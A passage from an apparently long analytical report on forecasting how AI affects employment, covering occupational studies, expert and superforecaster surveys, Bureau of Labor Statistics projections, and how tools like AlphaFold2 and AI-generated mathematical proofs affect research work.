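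*New Frontiers* also points to a feature missing from the nine-case table, which is whether a technology creates new tasks for people. About 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau added after 1940. New titles appeared faster in occupations with more augmentation, but not in those with more automation. They also appeared faster where an ageing population or other demographic changes raised demand, so demand and new tasks are not independent. A forecaster could perhaps have guessed which occupations would gain new tasks, but could hardly have guessed what the tasks would be.

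### An occupation can grow while its workers lose

In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) instead divided each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine, using GPT-4 to classify them. They then looked for breakthrough patents that resembled either kind, and treated technology for routine tasks as labour-saving and technology for non-routine tasks as labour-augmenting.

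Increasing an occupation's exposure to labour-saving technology from the median to the 90th percentile reduced its total pay within an industry by 4.6 per cent over the following decade. The same increase in exposure to labour-augmenting technology raised total pay by 9.1 per cent, mostly by adding jobs. Because the patents come before the change in employment, this comparison is closer to a real forecast than *New Frontiers* is. But GPT-4 learned from text that describes what computers later did, so the classification of tasks may reflect some hindsight.

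Kogan and colleagues also followed individual workers with earnings records from 1978 to 2016. Labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of people already in the occupation by 2.2 to 2.9 per cent over five years. Labour-augmenting technology also reduced their earnings, by 1 to 1.7 per cent, while new entrants earned more. The losses were largest among older and better-paid workers, probably because some of their skills became obsolete. A forecaster who correctly predicts that a technology will complement an occupation may therefore still mislead the people already working in it.

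### Tests of other features

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, tested whether people who judge work fare better than people who produce it. This test concerns who checks the work, which is related to how much effort checking takes but distinct from it. Gan had a language model score 19,265 task descriptions by how far each consists of producing something, such as drafting a report, rather than judging it. On a sample of 200 tasks, the model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four human coders' scores.

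White-collar occupations with more production work grew more slowly between 2019 and 2025. But across 284 occupations, the new scores added only 1.1 percentage points to the share of variation in growth that Gan could explain, while the US Department of Labor's existing ratings of judging and supervising added 5.8 points. Production-heavy occupations had also grown more slowly since 2012, and this pattern did not change after ChatGPT appeared, so the feature may be useful for forecasting without being evidence of an effect specific to AI.

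Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found that AI can raise demand for workers when their exposure to it is concentrated in a few tasks. This supports another feature in the table, whether machines leave some tasks to people. The overall effect on employment was small because firms that became more productive hired more people across all occupations.

Acemoglu and colleagues' study of 500 groups of American workers has the highest explanatory power. Automation and new tasks together account for 67 to 84 per cent of the differences in wage growth between groups from 1980 to 2016, and 53 to 68 per cent of the differences in employment. But the study measured these task changes after they had happened, and a forecaster in 1980 would have had to predict them.

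A feature that has long been a good predictor can also stop being one. Liu et al. (2025) linked patents to occupations over almost two centuries and found that twentieth-century technology consistently raised demand for better-educated and better-paid work, so an occupation's education requirements would have been a good predictor for most of that time. Their model now predicts that AI will reverse this pattern.

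Researchers have recently started to score some of these features before the outcome is known. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) ranks 923 occupations by combining what AI can do with the risk of letting it do the work. Data scientists are near the top and highway maintenance workers near the bottom. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) lowers an occupation's score where personal contact, regulation or physical work would prevent AI from handling a whole process. Postal clerks fall well down its ranking as a result. OpenAI compared its framework, which includes human necessity and demand, with data on how people use ChatGPT. This comparison can show whether people use AI in an occupation, but not whether the occupation will lose jobs.

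The scores depend heavily on who calculates them. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review that found different methods often lead to contradictory conclusions. But the scores are already public, so nobody can adjust them to fit later events, and they cover hundreds of occupations that weren't chosen for being famous.

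## Why do forecasters overlook these features?

Some of these features were hard to see in advance, but forecasters also missed things they could have checked, such as what radiologists do when they aren't reading scans. The best direct evidence of why forecasters overlooked a feature is the reasoning they wrote down. Where they gave none, an explanation can be little more than plausible.

### Errors that overstate replacement

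Hinton's forecast about radiologists **treated success at a test as the ability to do a job**, since he later said he had meant only image analysis. Self-driving vehicles are a similar case. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, predicted that autonomous cars would be widely available within five years, and many writers expected truck drivers to lose their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not adjust its projections for this, because it expected regulation and safety concerns to delay the vehicles. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) reports that the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

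Another common explanation is that forecasters understand the technology but not the occupations it affects. Frey and Osborne, for example, labelled occupations with the help of machine-learning researchers. But if this were the main problem, AI specialists should expect more job losses than economists do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups expected almost the same share of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2030. Neither group does the jobs in question, so the comparison is only a partial test.

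The data that forecasters use are a better-documented cause. In August 2026 the Bureau began to publish *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sorts 831 occupations into four categories, from low to very high exposure. It combines three measures of what AI could do with two of what people already use Claude and Copilot for. All five treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, abilities or activities, so anyone who forecasts from them alone will miss bottlenecks. The Bureau warns that the categories are not forecasts of employment.

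The **lump-of-labour fallacy** is the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. Cheaper production leaves customers with money to spend on other things, which also take work to make, so a machine that does a tenth of the work need not leave a tenth of the workers idle. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that growth in other sectors can more than make up for the jobs lost, as long as total demand in the economy holds up.

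Careful pessimists seldom assume that the amount of work is fixed, although their critics often accuse them of it. Atkinson (2016), in *Technology may disrupt occupations, but it won’t kill jobs*, quotes a 1927 warning by James Davis, then US Secretary of Labor. Davis accepted that new industries had always absorbed displaced workers, but feared that new machinery was now arriving faster than new industries. Leontief had a similar worry in 1983. Both may have been wrong about the speeds, but neither treated the amount of work as fixed. A better example of that mistake is the listing for a 1978 BBC programme on microprocessors, reprinted in the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026). It describes offices, shops and factories becoming "more productive in a way that will cost millions of jobs".

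Within a single occupation, the same assumption amounts to ignoring the price elasticity of demand, and it is sometimes nearly correct. For example, the number of insurance claims depends mostly on accidents and storms, and hardly at all on the cost of assessing the damage.

Forecasters may also **fail to imagine new work**. Between 2011 and 2023, 18 per cent of American workers held jobs introduced since 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* A forecast in 1970 that covered only existing occupations would have missed the work that nearly one in five of them would do. Some new jobs had little to do with technology. "Mental health aide", a new title in 1970, and "conference planner", new in 1990, reflect changes in what people wanted and could afford.

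The 18 per cent figure shows how much a forecaster could miss, but not that forecasters usually forget about new work. Eric Maskin, a Harvard economist on the Clark Center's panel, wrote that many jobs would surely go but that "we don't know yet how many new ones will be created". For Maskin, at least, the difficulty is estimating the number of new jobs.

New jobs also don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones, so a forecaster who correctly predicts new work could still give a 55-year-old clerk bad advice. The MIT Stone Center reports that workers under 30 are the most likely to hold these new jobs and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. New work pays more than existing work for similar people, especially when it comes from new technology, but the pay advantage shrinks as more people learn the skills. For workers without a degree, recent new jobs have mostly been in health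 and personal services, which tend to pay less than the factory and office jobs that were new in 1950.

### Errors that understate replacement

Atkinson's own forecast is a clear example of **projecting past trends**. In 2016, Atkinson was confident that unemployment and labour force participation would be much the same in 2040, almost entirely because earlier fears of technological unemployment had always been misplaced. Atkinson did expect upheaval in particular occupations, and in the same essay imagined online courses reducing the number of university professors from 1.7 million to 500,000.

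Forecasters have good reason to rely on trends, because doing so usually works. Maxim Massenkoff, an economist, used a language model to convert decades of the Bureau's written job outlooks into numbers. Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025) reports that occupations the Bureau expected to grow strongly did grow more than others, but its outlooks were only slightly more accurate than extending the previous decade's growth. Departing from the trend can also lead to errors. In 1963 the Bureau expected supersonic airliners, which never became common, to slow the growth in pilots' jobs by letting airlines carry more passengers without a matching increase in planes and crews.

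A trend gives no warning of its own end, however, as the handloom weavers and bank tellers showed.

Forecasters also tend to **assume that today's remaining tasks will stay human**. In the Bureau's projection for lawyers, for example, Machovec and colleagues argue that lawyers will still have to review AI's work because it can contain errors and because existing tools cannot provide the legal context that a person can. They were writing about the tools of June 2024, but the projection runs to 2033. The new exposure categories have a similar problem, since the three measures of what AI could do consider only systems available by mid-2023.

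Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both specialists and trained forecasters underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. In another of the Institute's surveys, summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. AI had done so by November 2026. These errors make it risky to assume that people will still be doing a task in ten years because AI is bad at it now. They don't prove that the same forecasters underestimate job losses, however, because a test score doesn't measure the ability to do a job.

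**The bank-teller story** encourages the same assumption when people tell it only up to 2010. Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* describes it as a parable about how a new technology need not transform a whole industry. But by 2025 the United States had about 30 per cent fewer tellers than in 1984. The shortened story has plausibly made some forecasters too optimistic, but there is no direct evidence of how much it has influenced them.

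### What AI specialists, economists and trained forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues' survey is the most detailed comparison of these groups. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting competitions.

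The main question about work concerned the labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 per cent in January 2025. Respondents forecast it for the beginning of 2030 and of 2050, first with all their expectations about the world taken together, and then on the assumption that AI progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost and no less reliably. The table gives the median forecasts:

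| Group | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Much of the decline is due to an ageing population rather than AI. To separate the two effects, Karger and colleagues compare the economists' median forecasts for 2050, which are 55.0 per cent under rapid progress and 59.2 per cent under slow progress. The 4.2-point gap equals about 11 million people in today's population. These forecasts are very uncertain, though. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probabilities for 2050 under rapid progress, the middle 80 per cent ranged from about 45 to 65 per cent.

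The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Better measurements of AI's abilities would therefore settle only the smaller part of their disagreement. The economists who expected modest effects often wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to raise productivity. These explanations are direct evidence that they relied on historical trends, but it is too early to call this an error.

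Karger and colleagues also asked which of 43 groups of occupations would grow by 2030. The economists' answers showed no relationship with how exposed each group was to language models. They may have known that exposure is a poor guide to employment. But their answers also changed little when they assumed rapid progress, a scenario in which AI surpasses customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. Perhaps they expected firms to adopt AI slowly, or didn't work through what the scenario implied for each job. Each person ranked only ten groups, so the survey may also have been too small to detect a change.

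Other surveys differ in what they ask and how far ahead they look:

- The median expert in the survey that Wladawsky-Berger summarises expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 per cent by 2030, while some leaders of AI companies expected overall unemployment of at least 10 to 20 per cent.
- In May 2026 the Clark Center asked leading American economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. Weighted by confidence, 9 per cent agreed, 25 per cent disagreed and almost two-thirds were uncertain. But 51 per cent agreed that AI would reduce the earning potential of many high-skilled workers.
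- A 2026 panel run by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a recruitment site, looked only one year ahead. A small majority (52 per cent) expected AI to be at least a mild drag on American employment, and 35 per cent expected a net gain.
- On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecasts for the change in total American employment are +1 per cent by 2027, −0.5 per cent by 2030 and −4 per cent by 2035.

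The forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* seem to consider more than exposure. They expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs, which score high on exposure, because they think schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. They expect robots to replace some warehouse workers by 2035, although warehouse jobs score low on exposure.

Few of these forecasts have a result yet. In February 2026 the participation rate was 62 per cent, already the level that superforecasters and the public expected for 2030, so their forecasts can be right only if the decline stops. Other questions about participation, from the Institute's earlier forecasting tournament, will have answers in 2030. The Institute also reports, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), that within nine months its panel raised its expectations of AI's impact.

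Atkinson cites a Pew Research Center study in which nearly half of 1,896 experts believed that technology would destroy more jobs than it created by 2025. American employment grew by 10.9 per cent between 2015 and 2025. This counts against the pessimists' forecast, although total employment does not measure how many jobs technology itself created or destroyed.

### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics allows for AI

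The Bureau's staff use exposure studies to choose which occupations to research, then read reports and interview experts before deciding whether to adjust a projection. The table shows some of their conclusions for 2023 to 2033, when they expected employment in all occupations to grow by 4 per cent:

| Occupation | What the Bureau expected | Projected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Car damage appraisers | Software assesses damage to vehicles | −9.2% |
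| Claims adjusters | Drones photograph the damage and AI estimates the payout | −4.4% |
| Paralegals | AI speeds up document review | +1.2% |
| Lawyers | AI speeds up research, but lawyers check it and demand stays strong | +5.2% |
| Personal financial advisers | Automated advice competes, but older clients prefer people | +17.1% |

The Bureau's staff do consider demand and the tasks left to people. Their reasons for financial advisers are specific enough to check, since they depend on older clients continuing to distrust automated advice. The newer *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that from 2025 to 2035 office and administrative jobs will fall by 752,100, or 4 per cent, partly because of AI, while total employment will grow by 3.5 per cent.

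The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes full employment in 2035, so that last figure is not evidence against mass unemployment. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the Bureau's method would show more output and the same number of jobs. The method could allow for larger gains in some industries than in others, but the Bureau says it has no data to base them on.

The main argument against the Bureau's caution is that it misses abrupt change. In the clearest example, the Bureau foresaw the change but underestimated its size. In the early 2000s it adjusted its projection for photographic process workers because digital cameras were replacing film, although employment had not yet begun to fall. It projected a decline of 23.6 per cent between 2004 and 2014, but employment fell by 67 per cent, from 86,300 to 28,800.

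The Bureau argues in its defence that bold adjustments would often have been worse, as they would have been for truck drivers. Both arguments have merit, and they conflict partly because the Bureau publishes a single number. Suppose an occupation has an 80 per cent chance of growing by 10 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of shrinking by 60 per cent. The most likely outcome is growth of 10 per cent, but the average outcome is a fall of 4 per cent (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4). A student choosing a career would want to know about the 20 per cent chance, but could not learn of it from either number. The Bureau could keep its main projection and publish a second one for faster technological change, although it considers such adjustments highly speculative.

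### How to make a forecast about AI testable

A testable forecast needs a measure, a date and a specified source of data. Metaculus takes its occupation definitions and employment counts from an official survey, so anyone can check the answers. Its forecast of a 4 per cent fall in employment by 2035 conflicts with the Bureau's forecast of a 3.5 per cent rise. The difference is large enough that later figures should show which is more accurate, as long as each forecast is checked against its own count of employment.

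If a forecast depends on a condition, such as rapid progress in AI, the forecaster has to say who will decide whether the condition has been met. If it isn't met, nobody can score the forecast. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average, so two columns of the participation table will probably never be tested. The wording also matters. In a similar question, experts predicted how a panel would later judge AI's progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute presented their answers as the chance that each scenario would happen, and had to correct its account.

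Forecasters should also give a probability. One common way to score it is to square the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the number of paralegals rises, someone who gave a 70 per cent chance that it would fall scores 0.49, and someone who gave 40 per cent scores 0.16. A single occupation is little evidence of who forecasts well, so the comparison should cover many. The Bureau of Labor Statistics checked 338 of its own projections, which it had sorted into categories from decline to much faster than average growth. It found that 87 were in the right category and another 100 were one category away. Such a record is easier to judge when compared with that of a simple forecast, such as one that assumes the previous decade's growth will continue.

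Finally, a forecast should include the **steps that lead to the result**. A forecaster might predict that by 2033 AI will let each claims adjuster handle twice as many claims, that the number of claims will rise by 20 per cent, and that the number of adjusters will therefore fall by 40 per cent (1.2/2 = 0.6). If employment falls by that much but each adjuster still handles only as many claims as before, the forecaster predicted the job losses correctly but was wrong about AI's effect on productivity.

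## Have tools that do part of research reduced the need for researchers?

Scientists have automated parts of their work before, and those cases are closer comparisons for automated research than weaving or banking. Electronic computers replaced the people who calculated by hand for observatories and laboratories, yet the number of scientists grew. AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein shapes, has so far left the amount of experimental work about the same but changed which proteins researchers study. In 2026, AI began to prove famous mathematical conjectures with little human help, and it is too early to know how this will affect mathematicians' jobs.

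### Human computers

Until the 1940s, a "computer" was usually a person. Human computers did long calculations for scientists and engineers, who decided what to calculate. Edward Pickering, who directed the Harvard College Observatory from 1877 to 1919, hired more than 80 women to do such calculations and classify stars. David Grier's history *When Computers Were Human* (2005) describes a New York project that began in 1938 and employed about 450 people at its peak to produce mathematical tables.

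According to a 1961 history of the US Army's computers, a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out a shell's 60-second flight. ENIAC, an electronic machine that the Army commissioned during the Second World War, needed 30 seconds. Scientists went on to calculate far more than before, and demand for calculation was probably very elastic. This didn't save the jobs of the human computers, because machines did nearly all of the extra work and nobody needed a person to calculate any more.

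Some human computers became programmers. The first six ENIAC programmers were women who had calculated trajectories by hand. At the Langley laboratory in Virginia, Dorothy Vaughan led a unit of Black women computers until NASA closed it in 1958, and then learned to program. Mary Jackson, who had worked in the same unit, became an engineer. But these careers are famous because they went well, and no study seems to have followed the whole group, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with telephone operators, so it isn't clear how many found comparable work.

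American universities awarded about 8,800 research doctorates in 1958 and about 41,000 in 2000, according to the National Science Foundation. Computers made some new kinds of research possible, but the expansion of universities and government spending on defence and health probably explain more of this growth. Still, the history shows that demand for people who chose what to calculate could grow while machines took over the calculating.

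Many researchers today both run routine analyses and decide which ones are worth running. What happened to human computers therefore supports opposite forecasts for these researchers, depending on which part of the job AI takes over.

### AlphaFold and laboratory experiments

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Structural biologists work out these shapes by experiment, and a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2 with predicted structures for 365,000 proteins, and a year later it had published more than 200 million. The predictions were often nearly as accurate as experiments, so a forecaster who looked only at the task of finding structures might have expected biologists to do fewer experiments.

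*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that researchers deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, at almost the same rate after AlphaFold2's release as before. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. Over 60 per cent of those deposited near the end of that period were based on experimental data collected after the release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects.

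Many researchers used AlphaFold2's predictions to make their experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and reconstruct the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. This is much quicker if they start from a similar structure. Before AlphaFold2, they used this shortcut for just under half of the proteins that resembled no known structure, and afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, when they used the shortcut on a protein without a close known relative, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

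But AlphaFold2 does not produce or purify the protein, and attempts can fail at every stage of that work. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) cites a large American programme in which fewer than 3 per cent of the chosen proteins reached the archive. Laboratory work remained a bottleneck even after prediction had become almost free.

The predictions also leave out some of what researchers want to know. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which some 10 per cent of the positions that AlphaFold2 rated most reliable were meaningfully wrong. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, whereas a drug developer may need its shape with a drug attached. Hill and Stein also consider the possibility that specialists with secure jobs keep doing the experiments they were trained to do, even if the results are no longer worth the cost.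 Leading journals still publish structures from these experiments as often as before, but this is only limited evidence against that explanation, since other specialists often review the papers.

To find out whether researchers changed which proteins they study, Mohnen and Gans measured AlphaFold2's coverage of about 530,000 proteins, meaning the share of each protein that it predicts with confidence. In simplified form, they estimated

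log(expected structures per year) = protein effect + year effect + β × After × coverage + controls

The variable *After* is 1 in the years following 2021 and 0 before. A β of 0.342 means full coverage increased the number of new structures by 41 per cent relative to no coverage (e^0.342 = 1.41). For proteins that researchers had already solved at least once, the increase was 64 per cent. Few proteins have no coverage, so it is more realistic to compare the quarter of proteins with the most coverage to the quarter with the least. The increases are then 14 per cent overall and 21 per cent for previously solved proteins.

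These figures are compatible with the flat total that Hill and Stein found, because β compares proteins with each other and doesn't measure growth in the whole field.

Mohnen and Gans found no increase in the number of proteins whose structures were solved for the first time, and those proteins tended to be close relatives of ones already solved. But Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found more exploration than they would have expected without AlphaFold2. The share of novel proteins in new projects had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year until AlphaFold2's release, when it stopped falling. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The decline might have stopped anyway. Sun and colleagues found the change only among papers that cite AlphaFold2, but this doesn't establish that AlphaFold2 caused it, because researchers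 with novel proteins have the most reason to use it. The two studies also define novelty differently, and it remains uncertain whether AlphaFold2 broadened or narrowed the field.

AlphaFold2's effect on other biologists is clearer. By making protein structures easier to predict, it created more work for them. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold2 with proteins that already had one, for which a prediction added little. Research papers on the first group, excluding those that report structures, increased by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers on the second. For example, a laboratory studying fertilisation in zebrafish used a predicted structure to identify a sperm protein whose role nobody had known, then confirmed that role with new experiments.

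None of these studies counts researchers. If experiments now take less time and their number is unchanged, laboratories may need fewer hours of work, unless researchers have moved on to harder proteins. There is some sign that they have, since Sun and colleagues found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold2 were based on poorer raw data, which is typical of difficult cases. The studies are therefore good evidence that experiments continued, but weaker evidence about employment.

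### Mathematics in 2026

AlphaFold2 automated one input to an experiment, but in mathematics AI has automated the proof itself. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of them solve a problem completely and another 27 per cent solve special cases. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6 per cent of them.

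The amount of human guidance varied. OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of its results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). In November Google published six papers by Cogentic, a system of many cooperating agents. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that people contributed only the initial prompt.

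In December Google DeepMind used Cogentic, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, to prove a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a 1984 prediction about number systems in which a number can factorise in more than one way. According to *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), Cogentic generated the arguments, but it isn't clear how much Pagano's guidance contributed. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, also worked with AI, using the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

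Even a proof that an AI model produces from a single prompt draws on earlier human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a technique from his own papers in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. This shows that his past research was useful to the model, but it doesn't show that anyone will need to employ him to produce future proofs.

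The increase in results has already changed how researchers review each other's work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in previous years. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee therefore limits each author to five submissions, publishes the submissions with the authors' names, and requires a video of an author explaining the work.

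Twice as many papers means twice as much reviewing if reviewers spend as long on each paper as before. But the committee lets reviewers use AI too, so the amount of human work may not double. Like the requirement that a physician read every scan, the video rule keeps a person in the process but isn't evidence that the process needs one. The video rule is also easier to satisfy than the scan requirement, because an author can learn to present a proof from an AI-written explanation.

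### Have checking, choosing and understanding become the scarce tasks?

According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Terence Tao warned the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that results could arrive faster than people can process them. Mathematicians would still have to check the proofs, explain them and fit them into broader theories, and if Tao is right, these tasks would become the new bottlenecks.

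Checking is already partly automated. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the Lean version of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long. That is too long for anyone to check by reading, but a computer can verify it. A person may still want to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem, which is a much smaller job. Proofs without a Lean version need more careful reading. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 results and repaired 14 others.

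There is a stronger case that **choosing problems** will remain a human task. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told The Washington Post that many possible questions are pointless and that scientists have to work out which directions are fruitful. OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had posed, some of them decades ago, so its success is weak evidence that it could have posed them itself. But AI has also begun to judge which problems are important. Leech and colleagues note that 90 of OpenAI's results concern problems that AI models had ranked among the 500 most important. Ranking known problems is easier than inventing a good one, and inventing them is probably harder to train because it can take years to find out whether a new question was fruitful. This is a reason to expect slower progress, but not to expect that the task will stay human.

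A machine can explain a proof to someone but cannot understand it for them. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. On this view, AI has automated the production of theorems, which was the part of the work that was easiest to count.

Bessis also gives an example of how a theorem can be proved without others coming to understand it. He announced what he considers his best theorem on a conference slide but never wrote out the proof, and he now thinks his claim removed the incentive for anyone else to write it. AI could have this effect throughout mathematics. If the credit goes to whoever proves a theorem first, mathematicians have little reason to spend a year explaining one that a machine has already proved.

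Understanding mathematics will keep mathematicians employed only if somebody needs a human to do it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 papers could use them to do many new things, some of them practical. But he adds that people could leave the understanding and application to AI. Mathematical research could then do without people for this remaining task, as telephone networks eventually did without operators.

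Professional Go players still compete years after programs overtook them, but this is weak evidence that researchers will still be needed. djbinder points out that Go is a contest between people, so stronger machines don't end it, whereas a theorem stays proved once anyone has proved it.

### Who pays for more research when it gets cheaper?

Cheaper cloth sold in larger quantities because customers bought it by the yard, but few people buy research by the unit. According to Mohnen and Gans, 62 per cent of the protein structures deposited between 2017 and 2025 came from academic laboratories and only 5 per cent from firms. These laboratories depend heavily on grants, and a grant-maker's budget doesn't automatically grow when results get cheaper.

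Suppose a grant-maker has $10 million a year and each result costs $100,000, of which $90,000 is researchers' pay and $10,000 is equipment. It can fund 100 results and pays researchers $9 million. AI then reduces the pay needed for each result to $35,000 and adds $5,000 for computing, so a result costs $50,000. The grant-maker can now fund 200 results, but pays researchers only $7 million.

A fixed budget means a price elasticity of demand of exactly 1. Researchers' total pay is the budget multiplied by their share of the costs, and AI reduces that share whenever it cuts the cost of their time by a larger proportion than it cuts other costs. To keep paying them $9 million, the grant-maker would have to raise its budget to about $12.9 million. It might do so because each dollar now buys twice as many results, or it might decide it already has enough results.

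Firms have a clearer reason to spend more if cheaper research leads to products they can sell. In drug development this hasn't visibly happened yet. Hill and Stein looked for an increase in early tests of possible drugs on proteins whose structures AlphaFold2 had revealed, and found none in the first three years. The estimate is imprecise and misses much of companies' work, which they don't publish. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists first have to learn what these proteins do in disease. Even then, developing a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years, much of it in clinical trials, so a cheaper first step reduces the total cost only a little.

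It is hard to find a buyer for pure mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics objected to OpenAI's release by saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson finds the objection absurd, and it is absurd as a view of what mathematics is for, but it describes demand more accurately, because OpenAI chose the problems and paid for the computing itself. Universities employ mathematicians partly to teach, so the number of posts depends on student numbers as well as on the demand for theorems.

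Proofs have become much cheaper. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Including failed attempts, and assuming they cost as much as successful ones, a complete solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. Someone who earns $100,000 a year makes the higher amount in about two months, and many mathematicians have spent far longer on problems like these without solving them. At these prices, people may well want many more proofs, but companies can supply them by running more agents, just as laboratories met the demand for calculation by buying more computers.

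Mathematicians would get more work only if there were more demand for what they add, such as explaining a proof or finding a use for it. Private buyers are likely to pay for too little of this, because anyone can use a clear explanation for free once it is published. Governments, universities and charities have long funded such work for that reason, so its future depends largely on their budgets.

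## Will AI replace the people who do AI research?

AI companies pay for their own research, and they would probably buy more of it if it got cheaper. Google's parent company alone planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Limited demand for research therefore threatens AI researchers' jobs less than mathematicians'. AI researchers' jobs depend more on whether the companies will still want people to do the work.

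Forecasters often confuse two questions. One is whether AI can replace human researchers. The other is whether research labour, human or artificial, can replace experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. A shortage of compute could slow progress without protecting researchers' jobs.

The equation for capital and labour also works for compute and research labour. Suppose both carry equal weight (a = 0.5) and a company has one unit of each. AI then becomes able to do everything a researcher does, and the company's supply of research labour grows tenfold while its compute stays the same. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour:

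| | Research output | Value of a little more research labour |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 0.50 |
| After, σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| After, σ = 2 | 4.3 | 0.33 |

With σ = 0.5, output less than doubles and the value of extra research labour falls by 97 per cent, because there is too little compute to test all the new ideas. With σ = 2, that value falls by only 34 per cent. If AI can do all of a researcher's work, a compute shortage therefore makes the researcher worse off.

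The example treats all research labour as the same. When compute is scarce, a badly chosen experiment wastes more money, so a person who chooses experiments better than AI could become more valuable.

### How much the remaining human tasks slow research down

If AI can do only part of the work, the tasks left to people limit the speed of the whole. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for this. When a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

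1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 90 hours of that work ten times as fast. The project now takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 10 hours would remain, so the project could be at most ten times as fast. If AI could do 99 of the 100 hours, the limit would be a hundredfold, so automating the last few tasks matters far more than automating the first few.

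The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts this weak-link argument in a more general form. The rate of progress depends on an average of what a laboratory achieves at each research task:

Progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

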